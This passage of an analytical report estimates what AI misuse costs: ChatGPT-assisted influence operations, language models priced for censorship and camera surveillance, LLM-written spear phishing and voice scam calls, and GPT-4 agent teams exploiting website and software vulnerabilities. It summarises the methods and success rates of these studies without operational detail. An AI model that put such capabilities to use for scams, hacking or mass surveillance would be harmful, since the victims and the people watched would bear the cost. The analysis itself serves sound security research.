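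The alternative is to own accounts with many followers, which take years to build. OpenAI observed how much followers matter when a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and got 57. All the tweets cost the same to write. Six tweets are a small sample and their texts differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,000-fold gap in views.

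The same user asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an annual budget of up to $600,000. The proposals included local agents, large events and paid articles in French-language media, and a language model does not make any of these much cheaper. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the proposals.

### How many people the campaigns reached

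OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate the influence operations it finds. A rating of 1 means the activity stays on one platform and attracts no outside attention. OpenAI's reports from 2026 include the following cases.

| Report | Operation | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | low 4 | Single-digit reactions to typical Facebook posts, but some articles in regional news outlets |
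| February | Pro-Russian articles in Africa | low 4 | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others, but articles on news websites |
| February | Rybar | high 3 | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers |
| June | Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy | 1 | Little or no reaction to most posts |
| August | A Russian-run "expert community" | low 3 | Few views for most posts, and 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel |
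| October | A Russian-run research centre in Latin America | 5 | False stories in news outlets, according to the operators |

The June cases come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and the August case from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Posts from fake accounts rarely attracted attention. The operations rated 4 or 5 had placed stories in real news outlets.

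The October case received the highest rating OpenAI had given any operation it had disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. The research centre employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their own research (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The most successful operation was thus one of the least reliant on AI for its content. In the same investigation, OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

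The International Burke Institute, the "expert community" in the August case, also saved money by an older method, copying. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, who used to lead the US intelligence office for foreign influence, agrees that few people saw the institute's posts but considers the infrastructure behind them significant. Brandt argues that AI let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that gave earlier campaigns away. Cost per post and view counts don't measure that advantage, which may matter later if the operators use the institute's reputation for something bigger.

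These reports probably understate the reach of AI propaganda. OpenAI sees only operators who use its models, and it bans them, sometimes before a campaign has grown. CopyCop, which runs its own models, regularly gets high engagement from real users, according to Recorded Future. This is partly because a circle of pro-Russian influencers promotes its stories, so CopyCop too depends on people with an existing audience.

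The clearest evidence that AI-written propaganda can reach many people comes from YouTube. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes 26 channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events. AI tools produced the scripts, voices and pictures, and in some cases the newsreaders. Together, the channels had more than 1.8 billion views and almost 2 million subscribers.

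That total overstates what AI achieved. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views. The counts cover each channel's lifetime, and some channels are years older than the network's AI-generated news, which began in the summer of 2025. DFRLab did not attribute the network to any government. The videos carried advertisements, so the owners may have wanted money more than influence. Even so, several other channels had millions of views, and part of the audience seems to have come through YouTube's recommendations, which were free to the network.

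Free distribution of this kind rewards people who can keep producing content when most of it fails. Individual videos in the network got anywhere from fewer than ten views to several million, and cheap production let the owners keep trying. The same applies to written posts. The Chinese user whom OpenAI banned recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. At Musser's $0.44 per handwritten post, each post that passed that threshold would cost at least $147 in writing. At $0.40 per million tokens and without review, it would cost about half a cent, if automated posts did equally well. The Chinese operation's costs were still far above that level, since the user reported that 300 people worked on such campaigns in one province alone.

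## Reading everyone's messages and camera feeds

Governments that censor or spy on their populations have never had enough staff to read and watch everything they could collect. Language models can read text and describe pictures. A 2023 estimate gives the cost of having them read text, and a 2026 estimate gives the cost of having them watch camera feeds.

### The price of reading text

The 2023 estimate comes from an online forum post arguing that language models would be the most efficient censorship tool yet. The post estimated that reading 120,000 words, roughly what the *New York Times* publishes in a day, would cost $7.20 with GPT-4 and $0.36 with ChatGPT. A fast human reader would need more than six hours.

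The post did not show its working, but its figures match OpenAI's prices if each word is counted as one token. Its $7.20 for 120,000 words is $60 per million, which is the price OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) lists for input tokens to the version of GPT-4 that accepted 32,000 tokens at once. Pike's *32K of Context in Your Pocket* gives $1.92 for filling that version's input, which is the same rate. The post's $0.36 matches the $3 per million in OpenAI's *Gpt-3.5-turbo-0613* for a long-input version of the model behind ChatGPT. But 120,000 words are about 160,000 tokens, so the costs at those prices were a third higher, $9.60 and $0.48.

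The estimates used more expensive versions of the models than necessary, which more than offset this mistake. Most news articles are short enough for the standard versions, which cost half as much per token. Reading the articles one at a time would have cost about $4.80 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with ChatGPT, so both published figures were 50% too high when they appeared.

Prices have since fallen much further. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. At that price, processing the 160,000 tokens would cost 1.6 cents, which gives the $7.20 estimate an error factor of 450. GPT-6.2 Astra is listed at $8 per million, which brings the cost to $1.28 and the error factor to 5.6. Luna is the fairer comparison because it very likely judges text at least as well as GPT-4 did in 2023.

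The post also predicted that models would become too cheap for any hourly wage to compete. GPT-4 had not reached that point in China, where wages for this work are low. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that job advertisements for content reviewers most often offered $420 to $840 a month. In *Service-Level Censorship*, published by the online magazine ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson report that a worker at a major search engine said frontline reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day. With 22 working days a month, a human check costs at most 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

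If each item takes 400 tokens, including the model's instructions, GPT-4 would have cost 1.2 cents per item in 2023, three to six times as much as the human reviewer. ChatGPT would have cost 0.06 cents, and Luna would now cost 0.004 cents, roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth of the human cost.

Even a whole country's messages are cheap to read at these prices. China had 1.05 billion internet users in 2023, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If each of them wrote 1,000 words a day (an invented figure), a year's text would come to about 510 trillion tokens. Processing that text would cost $51 million with Luna, and would have cost about $770 million with ChatGPT in 2023. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance", or public security, in 2019. Even the ChatGPT cost is less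 than half a percent of that sum. Instructions and output would multiply the cost, but it would still be small by comparison.

### The price of watching cameras

Cameras produce far more data. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March 2026, Patel assumed 100 million security cameras in the United States, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame. He took $0.10 per million input tokens as the price of a fairly good open-weight model. A camera then supplies 8,640 frames a day, or 3.15 million a year, and the total is

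3.15 million frames × 100 million cameras × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens = $31.5 billion

Patel rounded this to $30 billion. It comes to $315 a year per camera.

Fifteen months earlier, Willison (2024) had calculated in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that describing the 68,000 photos in his library with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, then Google's cheapest model, would cost $1.68. This seemed so low that he did the calculation three times. At that price per picture, describing the images from Patel's cameras would cost $7.8 billion a year, a quarter of Patel's figure.

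Two of Willison's assumptions lowered his figure. He assumed 260 tokens per picture instead of Patel's 1,000, a factor of 3.8, and a price of $0.0375 per million input tokens instead of $0.10, a factor of 2.7. Together these made his input cost about a tenth of Patel's. But Willison also included the cost of the descriptions, which Patel left out. At about 100 output tokens each and $0.15 per million, they multiplied Willison's cost per picture by 2.5.

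Both token counts are correct, because Google Cloud counts an input image as 258 tokens for one current model and 1,120 for another. A higher count generally preserves more detail. An agency would want that detail for reading number plates but not for counting people in a square.

Analyzing real-time video costs more than analyzing occasional stills. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) cited Willison's calculation as a warning about surveillance and estimated that analyzing video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, watching 100 million cameras continuously would cost $88 billion a year. At Google's August 2026 price for live video input, $0.002 a minute, it would cost $105 billion.

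### Where the forecasts stand

Patel forecast that watching the whole country would cost $3 billion in March 2027 and $300 million in March 2028. He also said that by 2030 it might cost the government less than remodelling the White House. His forecasts assume that prices fall tenfold each year, which is at the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured for text models. If prices had fallen that fast since March, the cost would now be about $5.6 billion.

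The table recalculates the cost of the camera scenario using each man's token counts. Gemma 3 4B is a small open-weight model from Google that accepts images. Its price comes from the comparison site ModelCompare (2026), and the price for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite comes from Google Cloud.

| Model and date of price | Tokens per frame | Price per million (input / output) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
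| Patel's open-weight model, March 2026 | 1,000 input | $0.10 / not counted | $31.5 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B, September 2026 | 1,000 input | $0.04 / not counted | $12.6 billion |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, December 2024 | 260 input, 100 output | $0.0375 / $0.15 | $7.8 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B, September 2026 | 260 input, 100 output | $0.04 / $0.08 | $5.8 billion |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, November 2026 | 260 input, 100 output | $0.25 / $1.50 | $67.8 billion |

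Under Patel's own assumptions, the Gemma price gives his estimate an error factor of 2.5. But Google released Gemma 3 in 2025, before he wrote, so the difference may come from choosing a smaller model rather than from a fall in prices since March. For his first forecast to be correct, a model that can still describe a street scene must cost about one cent per million tokens by March 2027.

Prices of small commercial models have both risen and fallen. Repeating Willison's photo job with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would cost $14.62, almost nine times what he calculated in 2024. The newer Google model is more capable, but an agency that only needs short descriptions of pictures gains little from that. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens, while American companies were under pressure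 from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI then priced GPT-6 Luna at half that.

### What the camera estimate leaves out

Patel's figure covers only the cost of feeding pictures into a model. If the model also wrote 100 tokens about each frame, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, as in Willison's case, the bill would rise by 40%, or $12.6 billion.

The pictures also have to reach the model. If a compressed still takes 100 kilobytes, 100 million cameras would send a terabyte every second, and keeping a year of stills would take about 32 exabytes (32 billion gigabytes). Storing only the written descriptions would take less than a hundredth of that space, but nobody could check the pictures later.

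People would also have to check the model's alarms. The cameras would supply 864 billion frames a day, so a false alarm on one frame in a million would mean 864,000 false alarms a day. Checking each one for a minute, at $25 an hour, would cost $131 million a year. At one false alarm per 10,000 frames, it would cost $13 billion a year. Once the token bill had fallen to Patel's $300 million, checking would cost more than the tokens unless the model raised fewer than about two false alarms per million frames. Current products may be far from that accuracy. Stanley reports that IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, tested one security company's new product and found some results incredibly impressive and others incredibly bad.

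The estimate is too high because it doesn't account for filtering out frames before the model processes them. Most frames from most cameras show nothing new, and Stanley notes that most commercial cameras already include simple analytics. If those analytics discarded nine frames in ten, the token bill would fall to a tenth at the same price per token.

Of the costs that Patel's calculation omits, access to the cameras is the hardest to estimate. The 100 million cameras belong to shops, offices, households and public bodies, but the calculation treats them as one feed. Even in China, connecting cameras is a large task. Shanghai's Pudong district runs a "City Brain", an operations centre that combines data from across the district. Ryan and colleagues cite press reports that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In 2019, a local outlet reported that it shared just over 8,000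 video channels with the police.

### What China is known to do

China is the best place to compare these estimates with real use, since its government has the money and the legal power to read what people write. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the online censorship there. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance run systems that scan text, pictures and video, remove clear violations and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. Baidu and Tencent also sell such tools to other companies, which has let minor platforms automate work that only the largest could before.

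It is less clear how much of this work language models do. Baidu's moderation products use its Ernie models, but Batke and Edelson find that platforms generally censor with lists of keywords and keyword combinations. Such a list costs almost nothing to run, and may also explain a case Law describes. In September 2025, after microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about immortality, a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it. The message disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

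People still make the difficult decisions. In the 2025 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, employers ask for reviewers with "political acumen" and expect them to help improve the automated systems. Batke and Edelson cite a study of censorship jobs that found no sign of technical advances affecting recruitment, but its 1.7 million advertisements date from 2015 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about the effect of language models. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, thinks repression holds the technology back because people who fear punishment write less dissent, or write it in coded language, which leaves the systems with fewer examples to learn from. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's spending on stability maintenance.

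A low price per token doesn't help a censor monitor languages the model can't read. Commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because so few customers use these languages, according to Ryan and colleagues. The government is therefore paying for models that can handle them, and one explicit aim is to monitor public opinion.

Many local police bureaus in China announced in 2025 that they had adopted the open-weight model DeepSeek. One in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues nevertheless judge that generative AI in city surveillance is still at a fairly early stage, and warn that both officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate. Much of China's visual surveillance relies on older technology. In 2022, before language models could have played much part, police identified protesters who had covered their faces.

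### What is known about the United States

There is much less evidence about the United States. Stanley describes commercial products that let a guard search video in ordinary language, and narrower uses of AI to detect guns or monitor drivers and workers. Neither he nor Patel documents a US agency running language models on camera feeds across a city. Their accounts would not include secret programmes, however. Patel notes that the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

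The clearest public sign of demand for AI surveillance is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department argued that the law already forbids mass surveillance, so Anthropic did not need its own rule. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute is about who sets the limits, and it isn't evidence that the department planned to watch Americans with AI.

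### Whether cost was the last barrier

Patel argues that US law gives people no constitutional protection for data they share with banks, phone companies or email providers, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. In his view, people have been protected because no agency has the staff to go through it all. Once AI removes that obstacle, he argues, the only protection left will be the political expectation that the government won't do so.

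The legal part of this argument is overstated. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past movements from a phone company. But Patel is right that purchased data is much less protected, and the phone records programme shows that officials can secretly interpret a statute very broadly.

The evidence against him is mostly about text. Reading everything has been affordable in China since 2023, so if cost had been the last barrier, cheap models should have largely replaced human censors there. Two years later, companies were still hiring reviewers. Some remaining obstacles, such as satire and coded speech, are technical, and better models may remove them. Others involve incentives that cheaper censorship does not change. Batke and Edelson cite research showing that Chinese platforms disobey some censorship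 orders because lively discussion keeps users on the site. Two years is also a short time for large organisations to change how they work.

The need for human follow-up limits some uses more than others. Software can delete a message without human help, and a government that wants people to be cautious may not mind if it deletes harmless ones too. Questioning or arresting someone takes officers, and cheaper tokens don't increase their number. Checking for mistakes also takes people, but authorities who don't care about mistakes can skip it. In Xinjiang, early versions of a police system wrongly classified some people as high risk. Ryan and colleagues report that the police had orders to follow the system unquestioningly, so the people it misclassified suffered for its errors.

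For cameras, the price may still matter. According to one report, China's Skynet surveillance network has 600 million cameras. At Patel's figure of $315 per camera, describing a frame from each one every ten seconds would cost $189 billion a year, nearly as much as the estimated stability budget for 2019. With the Gemma prices and Willison's token counts, it would cost $35 billion a year. If Patel's forecast for March 2028 is right, the annual cost will fall to about $1.9 billion, and cost will no longer be a plausible reason for China to leave most of its footage unanalyzed.

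## Phishing emails and scam calls

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link, revealing a password or sending money. Bulk phishing has long been nearly free, because criminals send everyone the same text. Spear phishing, which tailors each email to its recipient, costs more because someone has to research the target. Three studies published between 2023 and 2026 estimated the cost of having language models do this work, and another did the same for scam phone calls.

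### The first estimates

For *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Hazell used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate emails to more than 600 British members of Parliament. The paper does not report sending any of them, so "success" meant only that they read realistically. Its abstract puts the cost at a fraction of a cent per email, but its sample email from GPT-4 cost 2 cents. Both figures cover only the charges for using the model, not the few hours Hazell spent on the project. Four hours at $25 an hour would add about 17 cents to each of 600 emails.

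Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether people fall for AI-written phishing emails. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, who expected targeted marketing. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked its link, compared with 54% of those sent one written by human experts. Emails that GPT-4o researched and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote also had a 54% click rate, or 56% if a person checked them first. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for experts and AI could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

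The AI cost 4 cents per email, and sending each email cost another cent. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target, so their profit calculation allows 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each automated one. At an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, they calculate that expert emails lose $2 an hour and automated ones make $95 an hour.

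But the experts in the experiment wrote a single email for their whole group. Half an hour of work spread over 25 recipients is 1.2 minutes each, and at that rate the experts would make about $81 an hour. AI therefore has a big advantage only when the audience is too large and varied for one email, which Heiding and colleagues expect to be true of most big campaigns.

The profits also depend on what happens after the click, which the experiment did not measure. The calculation assumes that 2.35% of clicks bring in money, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing, and that each of those brings in $136. On these assumptions, an automated email earns $1.72 on average. Building the tool took an estimated 260 hours, worth $16,120, so a criminal would need 10,213 targets to break even. At that scale, the full cost per email is $1.72, or 43 times the AI charges.

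### Scam calls

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) had GPT-4o carry out five phone scams, five times each. A call counted as a success if it achieved its aim on a real website or app, such as moving money out of a Bank of America account. Nine of the 25 calls (36%) succeeded, at a reported average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam.

That average leaves out the failed calls. If they cost as much as successful calls of the same type, the 25 calls cost $16.35 in total, or $1.82 per success. The bank transfer worked once in five attempts at $2.51 each, or $12.55 per success.

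A researcher played a gullible victim in every call, so the 36% success rate doesn't measure persuasion. If only one person in a hundred cooperated and each call to the others cost 5 cents before they hung up (both figures are invented), a successful scam would take about 278 calls and cost nearly $16.

### Checking the lowest figure

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, $0.002 to $0.004 per email. Five models wrote 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and the researchers measured token use on 105 samples per model. They had 70 volunteers rate screenshots of emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5, and sent nothing to the 200 people. The AI emails averaged 2.75, genuine office emails about 3 and real phishing emails 4.44.

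The study gives GPT-4o's price as $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Those were the prices of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o had cost $2.50 and $10 since late 2024. The emails that the study attributes to GPT-4 took 553 input and 208 output tokens on average, which gives these costs:

| Model whose price is used | Price per million (input / output) | Cost per email | Cost of 10,000 emails |
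|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 0.35 cents | $35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 / $30 | 1.2 cents | $118 |
| Original GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | 2.9 cents | $291 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, November 2026 | $0.25 / $1.50 | 0.045 cents | $4.50 |

The published cost range matches GPT-4o's actual price, not the price printed beside it, so the error is probably in the text rather than the calculation. But if the original GPT-4 wrote the emails, the range is 7 to 15 times too low.

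The estimate also seems to leave out the cost of having GPT-4o describe the pictures in the Instagram posts, which it did before the models wrote any emails. The 553 input tokens are too few to include that step. At 1,000 tokens per picture, describing ten posts would cost 2.5 cents, seven times as much as writing the email.

None of this changes whether spear phishing is profitable. Even at 2.9 cents, an email costs less than 2% of the $1.72 it earns under Heiding and colleagues' assumptions. For 10,000 emails, the original GPT-4 costs $256 more than GPT-4o, which is about four hours' pay for the engineer who builds the tool.

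The error would matter for bulk phishing, where each email earns very little. If one email in 100,000 brought in $136, the average email would earn 0.14 cents. Writing each email individually would then lose money at GPT-4o's price but make money at Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's.

### What victims report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. Victims reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

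For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that refer to AI. There were 22,364 of them, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. Whether a message costs 4 cents or several dollars makes little difference to a criminal who expects to steal $40,000.

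The FBI warns that its count of scams involving AI may be too low. The count depends on victims noticing the AI, and a well-written email gives them no reason to suspect it, so the count could fall as models improve. On the other hand, some victims may blame AI for scams that didn't use it, and some of the scammers who used AI would have stolen the money without it.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, as is the group's estimate for cryptocurrency scams. The group apparently multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor to allow for unreported crime, so its estimate for AI fraud is based on the same data.

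### Why the baselines are weak

Nobody knows what share of losses victims report. In their review for the research organisation GovAI, Lukosiute and colleagues show that the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion implies about $630 billion in losses worldwide if victims report 10% of them, but $70 billion if they report 90%.

The review's own estimate of $500 billion a year avoids this problem by using surveys, which ask a sample of people or businesses whether they were victims. About $200 billion of it is losses by businesses and public bodies. In a British survey, 43% of businesses suffered a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered harm, and the worst incident cost each harmed business £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, that is $726 each. The review triples this figure to cover lesser incidents, calling the multiplier a subjective judgement, and then scales the result up to the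 whole British economy and the world.

Losses by individuals account for another $200 billion, based on a survey of about 10,000 Americans that covered six types of crime. To include other types, the calculation assumes that these six make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. The review also gives a 2024 figure of 14% for this share, which would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to roughly $740 billion, still within the review's 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The survey dates from summer 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show any effect of today's AI.

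The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. Market researchers estimate global cybersecurity spending at $155 billion to $244 billion. The review uses a rounded figure of $200 billion and assumes that half of it went on prevention.

Even experts' best guesses change a lot. In a 2024 answer on the forum LessWrong, Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the review, put the cost at roughly $30 billion to $300 billion a year. Less than two years later, the review's central estimate was above that range.

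### How the totals reached trillions

Some of the largest figures describe potential losses rather than actual ones. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the first two leave out the probability of an attack. The second also treats all assets as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applies it to whole industries. Its total is about 22% of the world's economic output, an implausible yearly loss.

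Other totals include things that few people would call cybercrime losses. Righetti examined a 2018 estimate of $1.5 trillion and found that $800 billion of it was trade on illegal online markets. Another $150 billion came from assuming that criminals steal 600 million personal records a year, worth $200 each, but those figures multiply to only $120 billion.

Companies also had a commercial reason to publish higher estimates than earlier ones. In 2015 the head of the insurer Lloyd's put the yearly cost of cyberattacks to businesses at up to $400 billion. Months later, Juniper Research forecast more than $2 trillion by 2019, and Microsoft's chief executive spoke of $3 trillion in lost market value.

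The year Juniper's forecast was for has now passed. The forecast covered cybercrime in general, not AI, but it shows how far off such forecasts can be. GovAI estimates that cybercrime cost businesses about $300 billion in a more recent year, including spending on defence, so Juniper's forecast was off by a factor of nearly 7. The security company eSentire published a figure of $9.5 trillion for 2024 without explaining its method. That is 19 times GovAI's central estimate and more than nine times the top of its range. GovAI leaves out some costs, such as lost business and stolen trade secrets, but they would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

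### Whether cheaper messages brought more fraud

A researched and personalised email that takes a person 34 minutes to write costs $3.10 at Russian wages. AI made it for 4 cents, about 77 times cheaper. Fraud has not grown nearly that much. Reported losses rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, and even if AI caused every loss the FBI counted as AI-related, it would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

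Phishing was also growing fast without AI. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, before there was much concrete evidence that criminals were using generative AI. Hazell notes that the security company Darktrace reported a 135% rise in novel attacks on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to ChatGPT. But that is one month of data from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

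Email filters are one reason cheap messages don't lead directly to more fraud. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that attackers' main difficulty is now getting emails delivered, not writing them. The 2024 click rates largely don't reflect this difficulty, because many email programs blocked the ordinary phishing email at first and the researchers toned it down until it got through.

AI also makes filters better. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter stopped that share, the average automated email would earn less than 5 cents instead of $1.72, but would still cost 14 cents for AI charges, sending and a minute of the criminal's time. The model flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but that is too small a sample to show that it would rarely block real mail.

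Even when a message is delivered, the recipient may not pay attention to it. Of the 101 participants, 41 neither clicked a link nor claimed their $5 reward within a week. The researchers warn that the high profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

Criminals then have to get the money out. According to FBI figures cited by Lukosiute and colleagues, the bureau's recovery team freezes or recovers about 70% of the money in certain cases where criminals trick American companies into making payments, but these cases are a small part of all fraud. Criminals can avoid banks by asking for cryptocurrency, which was involved in over half of the losses reported in 2025, according to beSpacific.

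Investment scams, the costliest type of fraud in the FBI's data, often depend on long conversations that build trust. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams with trafficked workers. Language models could replace much of that labour, which would save the groups far more than cheaper first messages do. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking recruitment at scam centres, which might change before loss totals do.

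## Hacking with AI agents

To break into software, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and an exploit (a program or series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw). A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. A one-day vulnerability is public and usually has a fix, but some users have not installed it. One-day vulnerabilities are easier to exploit because an attacker can learn where to look from the published description, and often from the fix. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to one-day vulnerabilities.

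### Three estimates from 2024

In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three estimates of what it costs to hack with AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and decide its next step based on the results. All three estimates are for GPT-4 agents that attacked private copies of software.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) set up test websites with 15 vulnerabilities and did not tell the agent what to look for. Fang and colleagues' one-day study gave the agent published descriptions of 15 vulnerabilities, nearly all in real software. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) used 14 real vulnerabilities and withheld the descriptions. These were not true zero-days because they were already public, but they were too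 recent to be in GPT-4's training data. The agents also received a user account when the attack required one, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain it.

| Target | Cost per run | Runs that succeeded | AI cost per success | Assumed human work | Human cost | Break-even human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | 5 × 20 minutes | about $80 | 12 minutes |
| One-day vulnerabilities | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | 30 minutes | $25 | 11 minutes |
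| "Zero-day" vulnerabilities | $4.39 | 18% | $24.39 | 90 minutes | $75 | 29 minutes |

The last column shows how quickly an expert paid $50 an hour would have to finish to cost no more than the AI.

A single agent did badly without a description of the vulnerability. In the one-day study, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability a third of the time but could exploit only one of those it found. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a team, in which one agent explored the website and sent specialised agents to try particular kinds of attack. The team succeeded 4.3 times as often per run as a single agent, which implies a success rate of about 4% for the single agent. If the single agent's runs cost $3.52, as they did in the one-day study, each success would have cost about $84, more than the human expert. Using a team cut that to $24.39 at the same token prices.

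### What the human figures assume

None of the studies measured how long a person takes. The times are the researchers' estimates, and the $50 hourly rate is based on an assumed salary of $100,000 a year. For the websites, the researchers carried out several of the attacks themselves, estimated that checking a site for a vulnerability takes about 20 minutes, and assumed five attempts. With one attempt, the human cost would be about $17 instead of $80, and the AI's advantage would fall from eightfold to less than twofold.

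The AI figures include the cost of failed runs, but the one-day and zero-day comparisons assume that the expert always succeeds, which makes people look cheaper than they are. The hourly rate makes them look more expensive, because many criminals live where pay is lower. Heiding and colleagues used the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour in their phishing study. At that rate, a person would have cost less than GPT-4 in all three comparisons, although someone with these skills probably earns more than the average.

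The researchers called their figures rough and did not present them as the cost of a complete attack. The figures show that AI and human costs were similar in 2024, but not that agents already saved attackers money.

### What the small tests can show

Each study tested only 14 or 15 vulnerabilities, so chance has a large effect on the results. Given five attempts at each one-day vulnerability, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%, but from chance alone the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 62% and 96%. The sample was also not random, because Fang and colleagues had to leave out software they could not obtain or get to run. Four of the 15 vulnerabilities also appear in the zero-day study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

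Success rates also differed widely between targets. If every run against the websites had a 42.7% chance of success, the agent would be expected to exploit 94% of the vulnerabilities within five runs (1 − (1 − 0.427)⁵). It exploited 73%. Two of the vulnerabilities were exploited in every run and four in none. At $4.19 a run, each success cost $4.19 for the two easiest vulnerabilities and about $21 for those the agent exploited once in five runs. The 20 runs against the four it never exploited cost about $84.

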